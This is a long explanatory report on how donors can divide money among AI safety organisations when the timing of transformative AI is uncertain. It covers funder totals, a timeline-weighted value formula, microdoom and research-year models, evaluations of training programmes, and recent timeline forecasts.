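# How to divide money between AI safety organisations when timelines are uncertain

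## The decision and the quantities that enter it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. AI companies do some of this work, and independent organisations, most of them charities funded by grants and donations, do much of the rest. Many of their donors worry most about transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation drastically. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so donors can't be sure their money will produce results in time. Work that produces results in 2035 does little good if the decisive events happen in 2028. Writers also set the threshold for "transformative" in different places, so a date means little without the definition behind it.

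A donor with one budget might have three applicants. Transluce builds tools for testing current AI models. The GPAI Policy Lab works on "proof of training", roughly a way for a developer to show outsiders how it trained a model. AI Safety Camp trains people entering the field. The forecasting company FutureSearch examined proposals from all three, among 18 open funding proposals, in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026). Transluce asked for $1.96 million, the Policy Lab for $2.47 million and the camp for $50,000.

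A testing tool from Transluce can reveal dangerous behaviour in a model on sale this year, whereas the Policy Lab has to wait for officials to adopt its ideas, and the camp's participants may need several years before they do their best work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grant to Transluce does one unit of good whenever transformative AI arrives, while the same grant to the camp does three units if it arrives after 2032 and none if earlier. The camp is then the better choice for a donor who puts the chance of an early arrival below two thirds, and Transluce is better for a donor who puts it above, even if the two donors agree on everything about the organisations.

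Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, has organised its staff partly around uncertainty about timelines. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), one team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, which many experts now consider possible, while the other AI teams hedge across a range of dates.

Donors to global health charities can use GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, but AI safety has no equivalent. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities. Michael Dickens replied that an estimator would have to make up numbers for very uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the results. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who had worked at GiveWell, added that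 the field moves too fast for an estimate to stay useful for long. Dickens still thought people should put more work into quantifying their beliefs, and he seems right, because a donor who writes down the made-up numbers can change one and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Who receives the money and who gives it

Technical organisations test AI models or study how to make them safe. Policy organisations draft rules and try to persuade officials to adopt them, and some, like ControlAI, openly campaign for parliamentarians' signatures. Field-building organisations recruit, train and connect people who will work on AI safety. Many groups do more than one of these things. BlueDot Impact, for example, began in 2022 as a training organisation and now also gives grants. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) sorts organisations into three bands by how much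 money they could use: under about $250,000, from there to about $2 million, and above $2 million. He notes that many have recently moved into the top band.

An individual donor may have a few hundred dollars or many millions, and usually has no staff. Individuals can still fund some things that institutions cannot. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* says that billionaires have most of the obvious causes covered, but that some partisan organisations and political candidates cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. Zvi recommends giving where one has local knowledge, partly because large funders have probably already funded the best opportunities that everyone can easily see.

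A pooled fund combines money from several donors and lets a manager or panel decide how to grant it. The Transformative AI Fund, successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, using money from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Both descriptions come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by the public grantmaking platform Manifund.

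Large foundations have their own staff and draw on one or a few fortunes. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion in March 2026, and the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion that year. The $1 billion also covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes.

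Manifund gives the following figures for AI safety, many of them estimates. The last two rows are sums of its entries.

| Funder | Kind | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Large foundation | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Large foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to donors, with its own funds | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Foundation | $30m | $100m |
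| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund with two main donors | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled fund | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | Mixed | about $17m | about $53m |
| All thirteen | | about $566m | about $1.85bn |

The totals are accurate only to an order of magnitude. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November 2026, so its $250 million is a guess. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving is the sum of two of its public grant lists. Coefficient Giving itself counts $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. On either count, it supplied well over half of the 2025 money, and it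 expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

More money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Grantmakers are in shorter supply than money. The thirteen funders have about 140 full-time staff on AI safety between them, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year.

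### The terms

Timelines are a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. For example, the distribution might give a 30 per cent chance before 2030, 40 per cent from 2030 to 2036, and 30 per cent later. Each of these three periods is a single timeline. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for planning with a distribution like this because the evidence is too thin to establish a date. *Proposal for "Timelines to what"*, a post for Coefficient's Substack, also recommends using distributions rather than deadlines.

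An organisation's payoff profile is how effective its work would be under each timeline. AI Safety Camp's profile might be close to zero for an arrival next year and high for an arrival in 2036.

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that a decision should take account of both leverage and probability. If transformative AI arrives while only a few people are working on safety, one more competent researcher may matter more than she would among thousands. Leverage is easy to confuse with the payoff profile, since both depend on the date. The clearest way to separate them is to use leverage to describe the timeline, with the same value for every organisation, and the payoff profile to describe how much useful work a particular organisation delivers in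 that timeline. A donor who rates testing groups higher in short timelines because "short timelines are where effort counts" has put leverage into the payoff profile, and will count it twice if she also includes it in the weights.

The counterfactual share is the fraction of a funded effect that would not have occurred without the grant. It matters because good organisations often have several backers. FAR.AI, a research group, reported over $30 million in commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the supporters. If one of them had not given, the others might have given more. FutureSearch's AI forecaster estimated the chance that two leading AI companies or government safety institutes would document Transluce's tools in official evaluations by the end of 2028. It put the chance at 31 per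 cent if a donor met Transluce's whole request and 21 per cent if the donor gave nothing. Ten of the 31 points depend on the grant, so the counterfactual share is about a third.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar, as opposed to the average dollar. *Marginal funding*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks charities what they could do with extra donations, for example whether they could hire an assistant and how much more they would then get done.

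Diminishing returns means that each extra dollar an organisation receives adds less value than the one before. FutureSearch forecasts this pattern for the Policy Lab. The first $250,000 raises the chance that an outside body uses, pilots or cites its work from 11 to 16 per cent, a rate of 20 percentage points per million dollars. The remaining $2.22 million raises it to 27 per cent, at about 5 points per million. For AI Safety Camp, which requested much less, the forecast rises steadily by two points for every $10,000. FutureSearch sells this forecasting service, and its automated system searched the web without contacting applicants. The forecasts measure whether others take up the work, which is only a proxy for whether the work does good. The outcomes also differ between organisations, so the numbers can't be used to rank them.

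Zvi objects to thinking only on the margin. If every donor pays only for what would otherwise go unfunded, an organisation is better off leaving its best project at risk than protecting it. This is a good objection about how organisations behave over years of fundraising. It doesn't change the calculation for a single grant, but a donor who gives every year should consider both that calculation and the incentives their giving creates.

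A discount rate is the percentage by which a result counts for less, for a stated reason, with each year of delay. At 10 per cent a year, a result two years away counts for roughly four fifths of the same result today. One possible reason is that organisations need time to hire and expand, which is why Coefficient Giving values money today above money in two years.

### The formula

Put together, these quantities give the value of a grant of size x to organisation i:

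```
value of giving x to i  =  c_i · (sum over timelines t of w_t · a_it) · g(x)

w_t  =  p_t · L_t · d_t  /  (sum of p · L · d over all timelines)
```

- c_i is the counterfactual share. If other donors would have paid for 70 per cent of the effect anyway, c_i is 0.3.
- w_t is the timeline weight: the probability p_t of timeline t, times its leverage L_t, times a discount factor d_t where one applies. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one.
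- a_it is the payoff of organisation i's work in timeline t, one entry in its payoff profile.
- g(x) turns dollars into effect along a curve that flattens. If g is the square root, a grant four times as large does twice as much good.

The donor averages an organisation's payoffs over the possible dates, weighting each date by how likely it is and how much work would count in that case. The donor then scales the average by how much the grant actually changes and how much the money buys. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between organisations are meaningful.

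Beliefs about dates enter only through the weights w_t. If one organisation is twice as effective as another in every timeline, changing the weights cannot change their ranking, so a donor choosing between them can ignore forecasts. Dates matter to the extent that the organisations' relative effectiveness varies between timelines. The counterfactual share multiplies an organisation's payoff in every timeline, so a donor who guesses 0.6 when the true share is 0.2 overrates the organisation threefold in all of them.

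The Policy Lab asked for about fifty times as much as AI Safety Camp, so a single curve g in raw dollars cannot suit both. It is better to measure x relative to what each organisation could use and let a_it account for the difference in scale. The formula also simplifies by treating c_i as the same for small and large grants. Forecasts like FutureSearch's already compare the world with the grant to the world without it, so a donor who starts from them would count the same adjustment twice by multiplying the gain by c_i.

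### What the formula leaves out

Valuing each grant separately and adding up the results ignores how organisations affect one another. In August 2023 four people making grants through Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Much of the first grant's value may therefore depend on what a far larger donor did afterwards. Training and research also make each other more valuable, because a training camp's graduates do more good if somebody can employ them, and a laboratory with a big budget does more if it can find staff. Valuing the camp and the laboratory separately may understate what they achieve together, while the same method may overstate the value of two institutes competing for the same officials' attention.

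Grants can also do harm. If a donor is sure that an organisation makes things worse, they can enter a negative payoff, and the formula will correctly yield a grant of zero. Zvi likewise advises donors not to fund a group if they think it is pushing bad policy. Disputed cases are harder, because large benefits and large harms can average out to a mildly positive payoff, which looks the same as that of a safe, mediocre grant. Manifund reports that SFF had enough disputed cases in 2026 to set up a panel of nine outside organisations to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was being debated.

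Finally, the weights stay fixed whatever the donor funds, but some grants aim to change when transformative AI arrives. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI and off-switches. Other money shortens timelines, and sometimes it comes from an institution that also funds safety. Schmidt Sciences funds AI safety research alongside a larger portfolio that partly goes to accelerating AI capabilities. To score a grant that shifts timelines, a donor would have to estimate how much probability it moves from early timelines to late ones, and how much better the world goes when transformative AI comes late. The second estimate is a judgement about whole futures and cannot be derived from a_it. The shift is too small to matter for most grants, but it is the main purpose of a campaign to slow AI down, so a donor who scores such a campaign with fixed weights will give it almost no credit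 for succeeding.

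## Estimating what an organisation achieves, and when

The payoffs a_it take more work to estimate than anything else in the formula, because a donor needs a separate number for each organisation under each timeline. These numbers depend on how the money would lower risk, how long the results would take, how long they would stay useful, and how much money the organisation could absorb.

### Building a payoff profile

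A grant lowers risk through a chain of events that ends with somebody acting differently. For example, a grant to Transluce pays engineers, the engineers build a testing tool, an AI company or government institute uses the tool on a new model, and the company fixes the model or holds it back. If the donor can't say who would act on the test results, the benefit is close to zero, however good the tool is. Donors can estimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds by writing a probability beside each step. If each of four steps has a 70 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all four succeed only about a quarter of the time.

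The delay between a grant and its results starts when the money arrives, so it includes the time spent hiring. It is about eight years for an undergraduate who is two years from graduation and goes on to a doctorate. A grant made in 2026 to teach undergraduates at that stage therefore yields little professional research before 2034, except from those who skip the doctorate. A donor whose early timeline ends in 2030 should enter a small number for what the grant achieves by then.

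Results also become less useful over time. A test designed for this year's models may measure little once the models have changed. Trained researchers can move to new problems, although some leave the field. The invented example at the start of this report assumed that a grant to Transluce would do one unit of good whenever transformative AI arrived. That is right only if Transluce's tools last or other people build on them. If the tools were useful from 2027 to 2029 and then mostly obsolete, the grant might do one unit of good if transformative AI arrived in 2028, but a tenth of a unit if it arrived in 2036.

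The curve g(x) depends on how much money an organisation can absorb, and it may not be smooth. During its ninth edition, AI Safety Camp told supporters that five donors had offered $7,000 through Manifund and would get it back unless another $21,000 arrived. The organisers thought the full $28,000 might be enough for a minimal camp. The $7,000 alone would have bought nothing, so a square-root curve, which gives the first dollars the most value, doesn't fit this case. A donor should write down the smallest useful grant as well as the largest.

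### Microdooms

These steps end in "lower risk", which needs a unit. One candidate is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. Three simple models from 2023 estimate how many microdooms one additional career in AI safety averts. All three assume the existential risk from AI is above 20 per cent.

In the logarithmic model, each new person adds less than the one before. Its inputs are a current workforce n of 350, an "ideal" workforce N of 100,000, and a total reduction A of 20 percentage points for a field that reaches the ideal size. The following curve reproduces the published result:

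```
risk reduction from n people   =  A · ln(n) / ln(N)

added by one more person       ≈  A / (n · ln N)
                               =  0.20 / (350 × 11.51)
                               ≈  0.0000496, published as 49 microdooms
```

The linear model gives about 10 microdooms per person. It assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that each added person contributes equally, so each lowers the risk by 0.10 / 9,650, or about ten millionths.

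The two models differ in their inputs as well as in whether they assume diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone don't explain the gap between 49 and 10 microdooms. With the logarithmic model's inputs, a straight line gives 2 microdooms instead of 49. The shape of the curve therefore changes the estimate about 25-fold in this case, and nobody has data that would settle which shape is right.

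A third model allows for differences in how much each person achieves. It assumes that the existing 350 people have lowered the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90 per cent of the effect. Someone at the 10th percentile averts 14 microdooms, the median person 31, and someone at the 90th percentile 269. The mean is 286, higher than the 90th percentile, because a few people at the top avert far more than the rest.

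The mean of 286 is 10 per cent divided by 350 people, so it is an average value, whereas a donor needs the marginal value. The logarithmic curve implies nearly the same average, since its first 350 people achieve about half of the 20 points, but the next person adds only 49. A donor who used 286 as the value of funding one more researcher would overstate it almost sixfold.

One reader objected that the impact at each percentile doesn't depend on the ideal size of the workforce, even though one more professional should matter less if the field needs ten million people than if it needs 100,000. The objection is correct for the model with unequal people, which doesn't use the ideal size as an input. The logarithmic model does, but the effect is weak, as a hundredfold increase in the ideal size lowers the result only from 49 to 35. Another reader pointed out that a microdoom refers to total risk.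 Two people can therefore agree on how much a project lowers risk over the next decade and still disagree a hundredfold about its impact in microdooms, if one of them thinks the dangerous period will last a hundred times longer.

The figures are also out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom 600 do technical work. With everything else unchanged, the logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms for a workforce of 1,100, or 29 if only the technical staff are counted.

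None of the three models contains a date, which is their worst gap for dividing money between organisations. "One additional career" could mean forty years of work, or about four if transformative AI arrives in 2030. Donors can still use microdooms as the unit of a payoff profile if they estimate them separately for each timeline.

### Counting research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which does research and runs training programmes, commissioned more detailed models in 2023. These measure the research produced rather than the resulting reduction in risk. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which is one year of full-time work, starting now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). CAIS scales other work relative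 to this, counting a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one.

```
QARYs per participant  =  scientist-equivalence × ability ×
    sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity
                          × time discount × chance of still being in AI)
```

The benefit of a programme is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

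CAIS illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist and working from year 2 to year 60. Without the programme, they would do nothing relevant to safety. Before discounting, each participant yields 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme yields 11.6, or 58 per million dollars.

This example becomes a payoff profile if the sum stops when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives five years after the grant, the programme produces three years of research and 0.6 QARYs in total. If it arrives after 12 years, the total is 2 QARYs, and after 20 years it is 3.6. The programme therefore produces six times as many QARYs in the longest of these timelines as in the shortest.

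CAIS instead counted research as 20 per cent less valuable for each year of delay. Its main reason was that young research fields grow quickly, so someone who joins a field of three people influences it more than someone who joins a field of 300. It also considered 30 per cent plausible, and noted that shorter timelines would raise the rate. A donor who already weights timelines by probability should leave them out of the discount rate to avoid counting them twice.

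The table gives CAIS's results before and after it adjusted for productivity, people leaving AI, and the discount.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs per $1m before | QARYs per $1m after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (secondary-school students) | $9,000,000 | 340 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars (undergraduate summer course) | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
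| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 5,500 | 390 |
| Workshop at a major conference | $110,000 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

The adjustments reduce the estimate for Atlas by a factor of about 70, because its participants are the youngest. The estimate for the student group falls by a factor of only 20, because some of its members are already doctoral students, and the estimates for the three programmes for working researchers fall by a factor of about 14. Whether student or professional programmes rank higher depends on the discount rate. At CAIS's rate, one research year today is worth as much as six in eight years' time. For someone who expects better AI models to make later research 20 per cent more valuable each year, one research year today is worth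 only as much as 0.23 of a research year in eight years' time.

The top figure is hard to believe. CAIS estimated that a $5,200 social produces 150 QARYs, while its comparison case, a year's funding for an exceptional scientist at $500,000, produces 84. One reader found in the code that the social was credited with about half a research year per attendee, and that CAIS had counted roughly everyone who stayed longer than five minutes. CAIS had also asked practitioners to guess how each programme would change participants' choice of topic, a method it admitted was not robust. It said that plausible disagreement about the relevance of different topics could change a result a thousandfold.

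*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers the first four rows, and the discussion under it shows how hard such a model is to check. One defender used citation counts to justify the tenfold gap between scientists and doctoral students. A reader who opened the code found every ability setting equal to one and couldn't see where the tenfold difference in ability assumed in the comparison cases came from.

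CAIS was also scoring several of its own programmes, and a politician's or lobbyist's work has no value when measured in research years. A donor could use these models to compare two training programmes with similar participants, but not to compare a training programme with the GPAI Policy Lab.

### Following up the trainees

CAIS assessed programmes as if they had not yet taken place. Evaluators can also look at what past participants went on to do, as Holton and Yagudin did for AI Safety Camp in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (2024). The camp commissioned the study, which discloses that both directors of Arb, the research firm that carried it out, were camp alumni.

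The researchers looked up 101 participants from three past camps. Twenty-one had first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, the researchers judged that eight had plausibly changed career because of the camp. They also surveyed all 249 past participants. Of the 24 who replied, four called the camp pivotal. From this evidence, the researchers guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become safety researchers because of the camp.

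With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, the cost per new researcher is $6,000 to $60,000. The headline range is narrower, at $12,000 to $30,000. For comparison, Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $53,000 a year for people to build up research skills and $80,000 a year for a working researcher.

The cost could be higher than the upper end of the range. If none of the people who ignored the survey changed career because of the camp, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6 per cent, and a researcher costs roughly $37,000 to $190,000. The study also couldn't assess the quality of anyone's research. Still, its data came partly from looking people up, not only from what they said about themselves, and it includes the figures that count against the camp.

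MATS, a research fellowship that pairs about 120 fellows per cohort with experienced mentors, has relied on surveys of its alumni. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni of the first four programmes, 46 per cent of those surveyed, replied in early to mid-2024. Of these, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on methods of keeping AI under control. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be from 36 per cent, if none of the others did such work, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. A later survey received 123 replies, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026) advises treating that survey's results as an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to reply.

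A placement rate doesn't show what would have happened without the programme. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10 per cent of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. Suppose a fellowship also speeds someone up, so that they start research in one year instead of two. It adds one research year whether transformative AI arrives in year 3 or year 12. If the person would never have entered the field otherwise, the fellowship adds two research years if transformative AI arrives in year 3 and eleven if it arrives in year 12. So a donor who thinks a programme mostly speeds people up should estimate nearly the same benefit for short and long timelines, while one who thinks it creates researchers should estimate a much larger benefit for long timelines.

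Nobody has published the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programmes, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, advertised that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" without defining an impactful role.

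Thomas-Walters adds that a placement enlarges the field only if the person wouldn't have entered the field anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. Nearly a third of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that many were determined to enter the field. One review she cites suggests that the field is shorter of senior mentors and grantmakers than of junior researchers. If so, another junior placement is worth less.

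The programmes reject most applicants and keep their scores. Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap comparison of applicants just above the admission threshold with those just below it, using public records to check who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Selection is imprecise enough for the two groups to be similar. The cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. The comparison would also answer only the question about the applicant, since admission records don't show the employer's alternatives.

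Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the fellowship exists mainly to get strong people into safety careers quickly. He also opposed randomising admission among the best applicants, because he expects human-level AI within a few years and thinks weaker cohorts would be a serious loss. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the near-miss comparison, which doesn't change who is admitted.

### The attempt at a "GiveWell for AI safety"

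Ranking all organisations is harder than evaluating one training programme. One evaluator spent about 20 hours testing whether Manifund could do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. There were more than 50 organisations to consider, so the evaluator first sorted them by purpose. Some use tests, audits or policy to try to make sure that companies build or release AI only when it is safe. Others try to make the systems themselves safer. In the second group, the evaluator found 13 non-profits concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Six of them were publicly asking for donations.

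The attempt ended without a cost-effectiveness estimate for any of the six organisations, and the evaluator reported being unsure how to rank them. Often the only public information about an organisation was its own fundraising appeal. The evaluator knew that Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus, but not why, or whether the others had applied.

More hours would have helped only to a limited extent. Kidd would like such an evaluator to exist, but gave two reasons why it doesn't. It would need people with serious expertise in AI safety strategy, whom grantmakers are already struggling to hire. Reductions in existential risk also can't be observed in the near term, and the available substitutes may mislead. For example, researchers still disagree about whether training models on human ratings of their answers, now a standard technique, has been good or bad for safety. An evaluator who counted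 papers about that technique could conclude that the work had improved safety when it had made it worse.

Some evaluations exist but are private. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated the impact of MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Another participant in the discussion wished it would at least release its rough calculations for grants above $10 million. I think releasing them would be the quickest improvement, since the work is already done, but an estimate a funder makes to decide on a grant is not an independent measurement of what the grant achieved.

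Individual donors also publish their own reviews of organisations, such as *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025). The donor who wrote it does not claim to be qualified to evaluate policy groups, but trusts nobody else enough to delegate the decision. The donor wants a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, and so favours groups that campaign for a pause. Someone who expects technical research to succeed would rank the organisations differently, even if they agreed with every fact in the review. Anyone who published a ranking for the public would have to choose between such views or publish a separate list for each.

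### Pulling rough estimates towards a prior

A donor who fills in a payoff profile alone will produce very large numbers. At GiveWell's rough cost of $5,000 per life saved, and with eight billion people alive, averting one microdoom is worth $40 million, so a career that averts 49 is worth about $2 billion. The microdoom models' creator concluded that GiveWell would recommend only AI safety organisations if its only aim were to save the most lives.

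Holden Karnofsky had argued against this kind of reasoning in 2011, when he was at GiveWell. Even if estimates are unbiased, the highest of many rough ones is likely to be one that errors happened to push up. He therefore argued that a donor should combine each estimate with a prior, a belief about how good such projects usually are, and rely more on the prior when the estimate is rougher. He added that most people who try this adjust far too little. GiveWell's staff had found that the longer they examined an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found in it.

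If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the adjustment is:

```
adjusted estimate  =  m + k · (e − m)          k = s² / (s² + v²)
```

Here e is the estimate, v is its typical error, m is the average value of such projects, and s is how widely their true values spread around that average. Suppose m and s are both 10, and a donor estimates a training programme at 100 with a typical error of 30 and a testing group at 30 with a typical error of 5. Then k is 0.1 for the training programme, which gives an adjusted value of 19, and 0.8 for the testing group, which gives 26. The testing group has the higher adjusted value, although its original estimate was less than a third as high.

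One reply is that the answer depends on the spread, s, which the donor has also made up. If s is 30 instead of 10, the training programme's adjusted value is 55 and the testing group's is about 29. A wide spread is plausible if a few people or organisations do most of the good, as the microdoom model with unequal people assumes. GiveWell can learn about the spread from trials of health programmes, but AI safety has no similar trials.

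This reply weakens the case for any particular adjustment, but I don't think it justifies using the raw numbers, because errors in this field are enormous too. CAIS's conference social scored 85 times as high as the median programme in its table. If true values typically vary tenfold and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 30, the same formula reduces that ratio to about four. I apply the formula to logarithms because the values differ by multiples. The assumed error is much smaller than the thousandfold disagreement that CAIS considered plausible.

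If every estimate is equally rough and has the same prior, shrinking them narrows the gaps without changing the order. The order can change when some estimates are rougher than others. A testing group's effect on risk may be as uncertain as a training camp's, even though its output is quick to count, so it is easy to be unfair to training programmes by treating their estimates as rougher. The error v has to cover the whole route to lower risk, including the steps nobody can measure.

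The natural prior for each entry in a payoff profile is the typical payoff of similar organisations in the same timeline. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, a camp whose participants would start work in 2031 has a payoff of zero, and a donor should not raise that estimate towards the average of programmes that finish in time.

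## Weighting each timeline by its probability and by how much can be done in it

A completed payoff profile has one entry for each timeline. To combine the entries into one number, a donor weights each entry, mainly by its timeline's probability and leverage.

### Current forecasts

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It revises its forecasts every few months, most recently in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates, from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The dates on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, fall between the two.

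| Forecaster | When | Threshold | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 from three forecasters |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
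| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): better than a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

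The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down. The panel's years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. Together, the panel's figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the different thresholds, since an AI company could automate its own research before AI could do most office work at a reasonable price. But an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything is at least as capable as the panel's AGI, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will progress. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares forecasts by their definitions and finds that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so a donor can't do much with that date.

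The AI Futures forecasts have also moved quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August it was November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The November revision followed an investigation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent. Their new estimates for the Superhuman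 AI Researcher range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, depending on the method. They published in a hurry and accept that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks this revision goes in the right direction but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check one of the main reasons for expecting the acceleration to continue.

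*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, is more sceptical. It uses data on how OpenAI and Google employ AI in their own work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend line would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it hasn't released anything as detailed. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so Naam and METR could both be right about the companies they studied.

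Forecasters' track records give some support to the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but 18 months of results are weak evidence about whether progress will stall in 2031. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of expert and finds none especially reliable.

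### Ord's case for a broad distribution, and Greenblatt's reply

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives two reasons for planning over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people disagree, and nobody is in a good position to know which of them is right. Individual forecasters are also very unsure. In August, for example, Eli Lifland's 80 per cent range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

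A single date doesn't show this uncertainty. Ord takes an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and splits it by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28 per cent chance that this happens in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

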